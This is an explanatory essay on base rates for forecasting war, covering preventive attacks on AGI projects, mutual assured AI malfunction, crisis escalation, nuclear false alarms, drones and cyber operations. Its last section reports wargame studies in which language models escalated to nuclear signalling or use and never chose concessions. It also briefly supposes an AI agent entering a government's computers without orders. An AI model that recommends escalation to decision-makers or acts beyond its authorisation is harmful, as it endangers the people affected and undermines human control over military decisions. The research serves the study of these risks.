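Harvard political scientist Graham Allison found a much higher base rate. In *Destined for War* (2017), he listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them (75%) ended in war. He called the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta.

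Allison's choice of cases is hard to defend, and critics including Steve Chan, in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), object to it. Allison includes the rise of Germany within Europe since the 1990s, which ended peacefully, but leaves out China's overtaking of Japan as Asia's largest economy, which also happened without a war. He counts the Soviet Union as a rising challenger to the United States, though its economy never came close to overtaking America's. An earlier version of his list had 11 wars in 15 cases. If a broader search added ten peaceful cases and no wars, the rate of war would fall from 75% to 46%, but a search that found more wars could raise it.

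The wars on his list also had different causes. Joseph Nye, another Harvard political scientist, has pointed out that Germany in 1914 feared the rise of Russia, so the First World War involved more than British fear of Germany. In 1941 the rising power, Japan, attacked the United States. To estimate the rate of preventive attacks, a forecaster would have to remove from the 12 wars any that a state started for other reasons.

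The 75% is also a rate per rivalry, and these rivalries lasted for decades. If the average one lasted 50 years (an illustrative figure), a constant annual risk of 2.7% would produce war in 75% of them. Using 75% as the chance of war between the United States and China in the next five years would therefore be a large error.

Nuclear weapons may also have changed the rate. Twelve of the 14 cases before 1945 led to war, and neither of the two later cases did. Two cases are weak evidence, but one of them, the Cold War, is the only case between nuclear-armed superpowers and the most similar to the present rivalry.

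Unlike attacks on nuclear facilities, Allison's cases involve fear of a general loss of power rather than of one weapon. But his transitions mostly depended on slow changes in population, industry and trade. An AI lead could grow within a few years, which would leave leaders less time both to adapt and to prepare an attack. The roles might also be reversed. If the United States reached AGI first, the ruling power would pull further ahead, and the rising power would have reason to fear decline.

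### Preemptive wars

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter found that only three (4.5%) of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

Reiter's figure, about 4.5%, is the share of wars that were preemptive. It isn't the chance that a state which fears an imminent attack will strike first, because the denominator is all wars, rather than all cases in which a state feared an attack, including those in which it waited. Israel waited in October 1973, although its leaders knew on the morning of the Egyptian and Syrian attack that it was coming. RAND attributes the decision to the political consequences of striking first, which outweighed a considerable military advantage. A forecaster can still use Reiter's figure to estimate how much of an existing war forecast is the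 chance of preemptive war. If the chance of a war between two states is 10%, the chance of a preemptive war between them would be about 0.45%.

Most attacks on AI projects would be preventive rather than preemptive. A government that expects a rival to reach AGI in two years fears a future loss of power, so its attack would be preventive. The attack would be preemptive if the government thought the rival was about to use AI to disable its nuclear forces. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that a state that feared this might feel it had to strike first. James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that AGI could make a disarming strike reliable, because nobody could test one realistically and the defender could use decoys, isolated networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. Karl Mueller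 of RAND argues that even if such a strike is technically impossible, a leader's belief that it is close could be enough to start a war.

### RAND's study of AGI and preventive war

The most direct study of the question is a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They set out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war, applied them to AGI, and worked through three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms but did not put a number on it. They also found that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

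The theory of preventive war suggests that the decision to attack should depend on how large a leader expects the shift in power to be, how soon it will come, how long it will last, and whether an attack would prevent it without unacceptable losses. For AGI, all of these judgments depend heavily on beliefs about the technology. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sums up the answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a trap in this for policy advisers, because hiding the importance of AI from governments seems reckless, but convincing them of it could make an attack more tempting.

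Uncertainty about AGI could make a preventive attack more or less likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that not knowing what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack rival AI programmes especially strong. It could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. A forecaster who raises the probability of attack because of this uncertainty has considered only the first effect.

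The nuclear record supports the comparison that Burdette and Demelash make between preserving a monopoly and preventing one. Israel is widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, and the three states it attacked in peacetime might all have ended that monopoly. Egypt and Pakistan considered attacking rivals that were ahead of them but did not. This difference makes sense because a state with a monopoly knows that the technology works and may expect to win a war, while a state that is behind has to attack a stronger opponent over a weapon that might never arrive. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it, so a monopoly isn't enough to produce an attack.

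"Low in absolute terms" is as hard to score as Reznikov's "low" before the invasion of Ukraine.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers would not let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in all strategically important areas. In this account, a state that feared for its survival would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres and power supplies. If every state expects this, none can safely race for dominance. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

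Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that great powers will find themselves in MAIM by default, and they advise governments to make it more stable. Readers have often confused these two claims, but only the forecast needs a base rate. Someone could accept the forecast and still think the situation terrible, or like the idea and doubt that any state would carry out the threat.

Several critics work at or with RAND. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined MAIM and its nuclear analogy in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but rejects threats of preventive war, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. It proposes that the United States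 make its AI industry harder to disrupt, so that rivals have less reason to attack it. If this worked, an attack would become less likely even if rivals remained just as afraid.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the main arguments on whether China would sabotage American AI development if the United States were ahead. Delaney notes that Russia might have more reason to attack because it can't compete in AI. The arguments against expecting Chinese sabotage include China's fear of escalation and its possible confidence that it could copy or steal American advances. Another serious problem is the lack of a clear red line. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI companies can enlarge their training runs gradually, so China might never see an obvious moment to intervene.

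Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have answered the critics, and Delaney combines points from the debate with his own. One reply is that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. China could also reveal its red lines through cyberattacks and minor sabotage before considering anything worse, which would leave time to negotiate. Critics also object that attacks on civilian AI projects are far outside present norms. Delaney replies that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

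The nuclear cases help with part of this dispute. Israel attacked Osirak when Iraq was not on the verge of building a bomb, so a state can choose its own threshold for attacking rather than wait for an obvious one. That makes an attack without a clear red line more plausible. The case is less encouraging for MAIM as a way to keep the peace, because Iraq could not stay below a threshold it did not know.

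### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, unusually, puts numbers on the argument. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He estimates a 60% chance that China, if it expects this, will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. If both happen, he estimates a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

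0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.252, or about 25%

Multiplying the figures is correct as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The premises don't need to be independent, though Delaney describes them as "largely independent". The second figure must reflect what China expects the United States to do, and Delaney recognises that China would be less willing to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

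The more interesting number is the product of the first two steps:

0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

Delaney's figures therefore imply a 42% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by six months or more, whether or not the United States then backs down. He describes the final 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but his definition of the second step already includes that delay. The 25% is actually the chance that attacks cause the delay and the United States then backs down. Neither figure includes the chance that threats alone slow development, which is how deterrence should ideally work.

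These are personal judgments made without a base rate or a deadline. If the 42% applied to ten years, it would correspond to an annual risk of about 5.3% for one pair of states. By comparison, peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities have happened somewhere in the world in about 3 to 5% of years, depending on how the June 2025 attacks are counted. If Delaney's forecast concerned only missiles and bombs, it would look much too high.

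His 60% is most comparable with the 29% of states that carried out a strike after considering one, since both figures assume that the possible attacker already has a strong motive. Replacing 60% with 29% gives 0.70 × 0.29, or about 20%. Even 20% is too high for a military strike, because none of the cases behind the 29% involved an attack on a nuclear-armed state. The estimate also doesn't account for whether the strike would cause a long enough delay. An Allied bombing raid in November 1943 set back heavy water production in Norway by only a few months.

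But Delaney also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and the restraint that has protected nuclear-armed states from airstrikes has not protected them from hackers. Horschig's list includes cyberattacks on American national laboratories in 2022. If China feared for its survival, it would probably attempt cyber sabotage, but it is much less certain that this would delay the United States by six months. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, is the best-known success, and estimates of the delay it caused range from almost nothing to about two years.

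It helps to estimate attempts and success separately. The figures below are invented, and all assume that China already expects to lose its power.

| Type of attack | Chance that China tries | Chance of a six-month delay if it tries | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack or covert sabotage | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Missile strike | 5% | 80% | 4% |

If the two rows are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 21%. Multiplying that by Delaney's 70% gives about 15%, compared with his 42%. Sabotage would have to cause a six-month delay about 65% of the time to restore his 60% with nothing else changed.

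That would be a remarkable success rate for one operation, but not necessarily for a long campaign. If each of twenty independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 64%. The victim would repair the weakness after each attempt, so later attempts would probably be less likely to succeed, although the attackers would be learning too. Delaney's number is therefore hard to defend for one or two dramatic attacks, but defensible if he expects sustained sabotage against poorly protected companies.

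Horschig's 70 attacks could provide a better estimate if researchers recorded how long each one delayed its target. But the researchers, like anyone judging Delaney's forecast, would have to separate the delay caused by an attack from delay with other causes. If an AI company finished a model six months late after a cyberattack, some of that delay might have come from a shortage of chips, a failed training run or a change of plan.

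## How often crises and machine-caused incidents escalate

War between two states is much more likely once they are in a crisis than it was a month earlier, so the forecaster needs a base rate drawn from crises. Using International Crisis Behavior data, Adi Rao reports in *Revenge of the Experts* (2026) that about a quarter of crises since 1945 involved no violence, a third involved minor clashes, another quarter involved serious clashes, and 17% reached full-scale war.

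How a crisis began and what leaders thought was at stake both made a large difference.

| Type of crisis | Share that reached serious clashes or war |
|---|---|
| Began with a violent act | 61% |
| Began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation | 19% |
| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders saw the threat as existential | 69% |
| Leaders saw less at stake | 37% |

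The 61% figure for crises triggered by a violent act includes serious clashes as well as full-scale wars. Across all crises, about 42% reached one or the other, and roughly two-fifths of those were wars. If we assume that proportion holds for every type of trigger, the chance of full-scale war would be about 25% after a violent act and 8% after a mobilisation.

Some of the 61% may not be escalation at all, because a crisis triggered by an invasion starts at the level of violence it is counted as escalating to. A forecaster who sees troops massing on a border, with no shots fired, should therefore start from 19%. Military moves led to serious violence four percentage points less often than words or sanctions did. Rao doesn't give the number of cases, so that gap could easily be chance, or perhaps a mobilisation convinces the other side to back down.

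A single crisis can also belong to two rows. If China announced a quarantine of Taiwan and enforced it without firing, the rate based on the trigger would be 19%. If Chinese leaders also regarded the loss of Taiwan as a threat to their rule, the rate based on the stakes would be closer to 69%. Averaging the two would have no statistical basis. The forecaster would need the rate for crises with both features, but would probably find very few such crises.

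### Rates for crises and rates for peacetime

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most in any year since 1946. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so about 0.04% of pairs were fighting. Almost all the others had nothing to fight over. A forecaster who started from 0.04% when two armies were facing each other would have to multiply it by several hundred to reach a sensible estimate. Rao complains that most published statistical models of conflict include every pair of states, which makes almost any warning seem alarmist.

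Using a crisis rate in peacetime causes the opposite error. The 17% applies only to disputes that have already become crises. For two states that are not in one, the calculation has another step:

chance of war this year = chance of a crisis this year × chance that the crisis becomes a war

If two rivals have a 10% chance of a crisis in a given year, the chance that they have one and it escalates is 0.10 × 0.17, or 1.7%, ignoring the small chance of a second crisis that year. Quoting 17% would overstate the risk tenfold. The 17% figure would also overstate the risk from a small incident, such as a drone straying over a border, because an incident becomes a crisis only if leaders treat it as one, and the crisis data leave out provocations that never became crises.

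The 17% also combines very different states. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider how smaller wars might draw in great powers. They cite Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally. The adversary escalated anyway in 41% of them. Yet none of the dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War became a direct war between the superpowers, although Soviet and American pilots secretly fought each other over Korea. If there were 40 such wars, none escalating this way would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7% per war.

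### Nuclear false alarms

Machine-caused incidents are much more common than crises. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 1986 count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week, none of which led to a launch.

Three alarms from this period are especially well known. In November 1979, somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into American warning computers, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles and found no sign of an attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made screens show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and American bomber crews started their engines before officers dismissed the warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite registered reflected sunlight as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer,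 reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more.

No complete list of serious alarms exists. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* counts thirteen contexts in which nuclear weapons came close to accidental or unauthorised use, but lists fourteen. It includes the 1979 false alarm caused by a training tape, but omits the 1980 one caused by a faulty chip and the satellite false alarm that Petrov handled. One entry, the Cuban missile crisis, contains twelve incidents. Most of the known cases are American because the United States has declassified more documents than any other nuclear power. Very little is known about cases in China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

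A record of 1,152 alarms without a launch rules out, with 95% confidence, a chance of launch above 0.26% per alarm. But with 144 alarms a year, a 0.26% chance per alarm would mean a 31% chance of a launch each year. Eight years without a launch would give the same 31% limit even if nobody had counted the alarms. The roughly 65 years without a launch since the first American missile-warning radars began operating lower the limit to about 4.5% a year. That is still high, and the record alone cannot show that the true risk was lower.

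Most of these alarms also happened in peacetime, when officers had good reason to doubt them. Bennett considers false alarms during a crisis much more dangerous because decision times shorten, safeguards are removed, and leaders are readier to believe a warning. Suppose a warning is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as without one. An officer who thinks the chance of an attack that day is one in a million should raise that estimate to about 0.1% after the warning. During a crisis, an officer who already puts the chance at one in 500 should raise it to 67%. A faulty chip that is only a nuisance in peacetime could therefore cause a catastrophe during a crisis, so peacetime alarms are a poor base rate for alarms in a crisis.

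### Mistaken shootings

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them. The case is therefore not a simple machine error, although it often appears in discussions of automated weapons.

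Iran did not openly retaliate against the United States, and it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. Some historians think the shootdown hastened that decision, because Iranian leaders believed it was deliberate and feared that America was entering the war. Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a stronger state would react to losing 290 civilians.

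Clearer machine errors happened during the Iraq war in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries classified a British jet and an American one as enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three crew members. Britain was an ally, so nobody expected it to strike back. Including such cases in a count of machine-caused incidents would make escalation between rivals look rarer than it is.

### Drones

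Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone on 20 June 2019. The World (2022) describes the incident as having many of the ingredients of a broader war, since the drone was expensive and tensions had grown after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement. President Trump emphasised that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

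Turkey provides a closer comparison. It shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, used wargames to test whether people respond differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three received the same scenario, but with a crew of four who all died. All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did.

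The split is unlikely to be luck, even though seven games is a tiny sample. If aircraft type made no difference and three teams would have proposed strikes anyway, random assignment would have given the crewed aircraft to exactly those three only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. The gap remained even when the pilot survived, so deaths don't fully explain it.

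The teams that lost drones still wanted to respond. One planned to escort later flights with fighters and threatened to use force after any further attack. The teams were also planning for a military commander, and civilian leaders with voters to consider might react differently. Losing a crew does not always lead to strikes either. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, President Nixon mobilised forces and considered options that included nuclear weapons, but did not attack.

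Lin-Greenberg's finding concerns the loss of a drone and does not cover drones that kill people. In January 2024, a drone from an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States responded by bombing more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023) warned that using armed drones could contribute to accidental escalation, especially where relations are already unstable.

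Confrontations can also become more common when the losses are less serious. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expected little retaliation. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports Lin-Greenberg's view that leaders now use force in a wider range of situations, even though the resulting confrontations often stay small.

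Recent counts from Europe fit the expectation of more incidents. The Fulcrum published a tally of 18 Russian violations of NATO airspace in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, though the tally includes some drones that are only suspected to be Russian. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) found nine drone incidents in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in all of 2025 and at least 15 in less than five months of 2026. On 19 May, a NATO fighter shot down a drone over Estonia for the first time. None of these incidents led to fighting between NATO and Russia.

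A forecaster needs both the rate of escalation per incident and the number of incidents. Suppose rivals have two incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 5% chance of causing a serious clash. That gives an expected 0.10 clashes a year. If drones lower the chance to 1% but increase the number of incidents to 15 a year, the expected number of clashes rises to 0.15. These figures are invented, but they show how drones could lead to more clashes overall even if each incident is less likely to escalate.

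### Cyber operations

No state is publicly known to have answered a rival state's cyber operation with a military attack. Iran apparently responded to Stuxnet, the worm that damaged its centrifuges, with cyberattacks on American banks. The closest case is from May 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using, but Hamas isn't a state and the two sides were already exchanging fire.

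This is hard to turn into a rate because nobody knows how many operations there have been. Victims miss some intrusions and keep others secret. States may also choose cyber operations when they want to avoid a war, as the United States did after losing its drone in 2019. If so, the low rate of escalation partly reflects those states' caution, and it might not hold for an operation that disabled a rival's air defences during a crisis.

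If an AI agent enters a government's computers without orders, that government has to decide whether to believe that nobody intended it. An ally would probably accept an explanation, as Britain did after the Patriot shooting. A rival might not, so a peaceful outcome between allies is weak evidence about what would happen between the United States and China.

### Safety, luck or delay

Machine errors have very rarely led to fighting between states. This record has three plausible explanations, and whether it continues depends on which one is correct.

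The first is that the safeguards work. Warning systems have several kinds of sensor, so an error in one usually shows up as a disagreement with the others, as it did in 1979. Engineers can also fix a fault once they find it. The safety devices on nuclear weapons have passed a fairly demanding test in real accidents. Bennett notes that none of 36 American accidents involving nuclear weapons, mostly plane crashes, caused a nuclear explosion, even when the weapons' conventional explosives went off.

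The argument that luck has prevented escalation relies on incidents in which most safeguards had already failed. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its commander, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Launching it also required the agreement of the second officer, Vasili Arkhipov, who persuaded Savitsky to surface instead. Arkhipov was reportedly the only one of the three senior officers who objected at first. Bennett asks whether the odds of a launch were therefore one in three or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments, but nobody can know which is true. Kempkey and colleagues cite research finding that, in the same crisis, an American base put missiles on alert so hastily that a single crew could physically have launched them, though it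 had no authority to.

The long peace between great powers since 1945 could also be luck. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) found no clear sign that the likelihood of a large war has changed in 200 years, and an unchanged risk sometimes produces quiet periods of this kind.

Kempkey and colleagues emphasise a third explanation, that people had time to respond. They argue that the Cold War record of zero reflects "successful, and sometimes barely successful" management of a high risk. Leaders had hours to decide, established channels for talking to each other, and some distance from the forces they sponsored. Autonomous weapons in a proxy war could remove much of this time by attacking a great power's forces before anyone in its capital knew there was a problem.

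The false alarms complicate this argument because the officers who dismissed them had only minutes and were still right. They had time to check another sensor or doubt a strange pattern, which might not be possible in seconds. Faster systems could give people more time if they did the checking sooner and left the decision to a person. The danger comes from systems that act on the result without waiting for a person to decide.

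Safeguards seem to have kept common errors from escalating, but luck seems to explain why rare ones didn't. Officers presumably dismissed most of the 1,152 alarms after a routine check, as they should in a safe system. In the submarine incident, the last safeguard was one man's objection, and a handful of cases like that can't establish that such a safeguard is reliable. In both kinds of case, the outcome depended on people having time to intervene. A forecaster can use the historical record for systems in which a person must confirm an attack, but should give it much less weight for systems that can attack without that confirmation.

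### Why war has no typical size

All of these rates measure how often fighting starts or passes some threshold, so they are of very little use for predicting how many people would die. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) report in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. Human height varies far less, with the tallest person less than twice as tall as the median.

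The sizes of larger wars roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which big events become rarer at a steady rate but never rare enough to ignore. The estimate that Clauset and colleagues use applies to wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, which is slightly more than half of them. Among those wars, the share that reaches *x* deaths is approximately

(*x* ÷ 7,061)^−0.53

About 25% of these wars would reach 100,000 deaths, 7% would reach a million, and 2% would reach ten million. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war only about 3.4 times rarer. The average death toll is unstable because a single enormous war can change it drastically.

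Wars usually become large by escalating after they start. Clauset and colleagues found that intense early fighting and long duration did not fully explain the largest wars. In each further year of a conflict, the yearly death toll had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling and a 1% chance of growing at least tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, but wars between states seemed as likely to grow as to shrink, regardless of their current size. The evidence on wars between states is thin because it comes from only 18 that lasted more than a year.

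Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of war. The expected number of battle deaths is 158 using the median of 7,900, but nearly 1,900 using the average for wars between states since 1946, which is about 93,000. Separate probabilities for a war that kills 1,000 people, 100,000 and a million are more useful, because neither expected value describes what a war would probably look like.

Even those would leave out most of the harm from a nuclear war, because the data include only battle deaths. The figure of 16.6 million for the Second World War excludes the civilians who died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

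## Adjusting a historical rate for AI

The rates so far mostly describe crises that people managed without AI. Before applying one to a crisis in which armies find targets with AI and officials consult language models, a forecaster has to decide whether to raise or lower it, and by how much. To do so, they have to explain how AI would change the outcome, look for evidence on the size of the change, and convert that size into a multiplier on the odds. The multiplier should be a range that extends below one if AI could plausibly make escalation less likely.

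### The odds multiplier

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is the same as odds of 0.25. If *p* is the historical rate and *m* is the multiplier, then

new odds = *m* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

new probability = new odds ÷ (1 + new odds)

For example, 17% of crises since 1945 reached full-scale war, which gives odds of 0.205. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 0.307, or a probability of 23.5%. Multiplying the original odds by 0.8 instead lowers the probability to 14.1%.

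Multiplying the probability gives almost the same answer as multiplying the odds when an event is rare, but for common events it can give a probability above 100%. About 61% of crises that began with a violent act reached serious clashes or war. Doubling that probability gives 122%, while doubling the odds gives 76%.

The multiplier also has to apply to the right step. AI raises the chance of a crisis if it causes more accidents between patrols, and raises the chance that a crisis becomes a war if it gives leaders worse advice during one. AI may also affect only some crises. If it doubled the odds of war in half of them and had no effect in the rest, the overall rate would rise from 17% to 23%, compared with 29% if it doubled the odds in all of them.

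### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the experimental evidence comes from wargames in which language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, play governments. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), eight imaginary nations, all played by the same model, spent 14 simulated days choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models, all now long out of date, and ran each simulation ten times. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), all five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and their decisions to escalate followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, was the most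 aggressive.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis game with no nuclear options to both language models and national-security experts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the people. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say more cautiously that the models' responses *can* be more aggressive and that they shift with changes to the scenario. A forecaster can learn more from this comparison than from any escalation rate on its own, because it concerns how models differ from people in the same crisis.

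Payne, of King's College London, then ran his own nuclear crisis games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

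| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars happened because random accidents that Payne had built into the game raised the model's already extreme choice to the maximum. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing.

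The best-known number from these games is 95%. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says this is how often the models "reached for the nuclear trigger". In Payne's results, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, a category that begins with alerts and posturing. Tactical nuclear use was less common but still averaged 76% across the three models.

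The 76% figure from Payne's games is a poor estimate of the chance that a real crisis between nuclear powers would go nuclear. Governments have been through many such crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. Payne's scenarios included fears of a first strike and threats to the regime's survival, and some had deadlines after which the losing side had no more chances. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. The 76% therefore depends partly on how many of the games had deadlines, though these are small numbers of games and the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too.

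Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, got very different numbers with a different design. They had experts write 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and gave every version of each scenario to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use itself in less than 2% of answers.

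GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Some of the gap comes from comparing whole games with single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 27% over a game. That is still less than half of 64%, so most of the difference must come from the scenarios and the rules.

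The models' answers vary even within one design. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of escalation prompts. Across the eight models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

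Elbaum and Panter showed that a user can easily change how much a model escalates. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, running each version ten times. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting, which took fewer than 50 extra words, cut its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, cut it by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, but they do show that an escalation rate is specific to the model, prompt and settings that produced it.

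*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tests what makes a model more willing to attack. Chupilkin wrote 640 versions of five invasion scenarios, gave each to GPT-4o mini 100 times, and asked for a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). Strong domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by 6 to 9 points. A closing window of opportunity, the factor closest to a distracted rival, added only about 1 point. But when he ran one of the scenarios on other models, the closing window added 19 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models' average scores ranged from 2 to 39.

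In one of his scenarios, which closely resembles Taiwan, a nuclear-armed power considers invading a self-governing island that it claims as a province. The question was whether to invade within a month, and the average score was 30. Reading that score as a probability would imply that China had a 30% chance of invading Taiwan every month.

A simulation is best used to compare models' decisions with people's. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares language models' moves in a simulated dispute over Greenland with those of real governments in the International Crisis Behavior data. Suppose such a comparison found that models escalated in 40% of crises and governments in 20% of similar ones. The odds of escalation would be 2.7 times as high for the models, but that multiplier would apply only to a government that had handed its decisions to a language model.

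### From machine advice to a human decision

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen and colleagues note. Language models are more likely to influence a war by advising the people who decide, so their effect depends on how much those people listen. A simple way to write this is

chance of escalation = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *a*

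where *h* is the chance that leaders would escalate on their own, *a* is the chance that the machine recommends escalation, and *w* is the weight that leaders give the machine, from 0 to 1. If *h* is 20%, *a* is 40% and *w* is 0.25 (all invented), the chance of escalation is 25%. The multiplier on the odds is then 1.33, much lower than the 2.7 from the simulation. If the machine were more cautious than the leaders and recommended escalation only 10% of the time, the multiplier would be 0.85.

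There is some evidence on *w*, though not for heads of government. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's.

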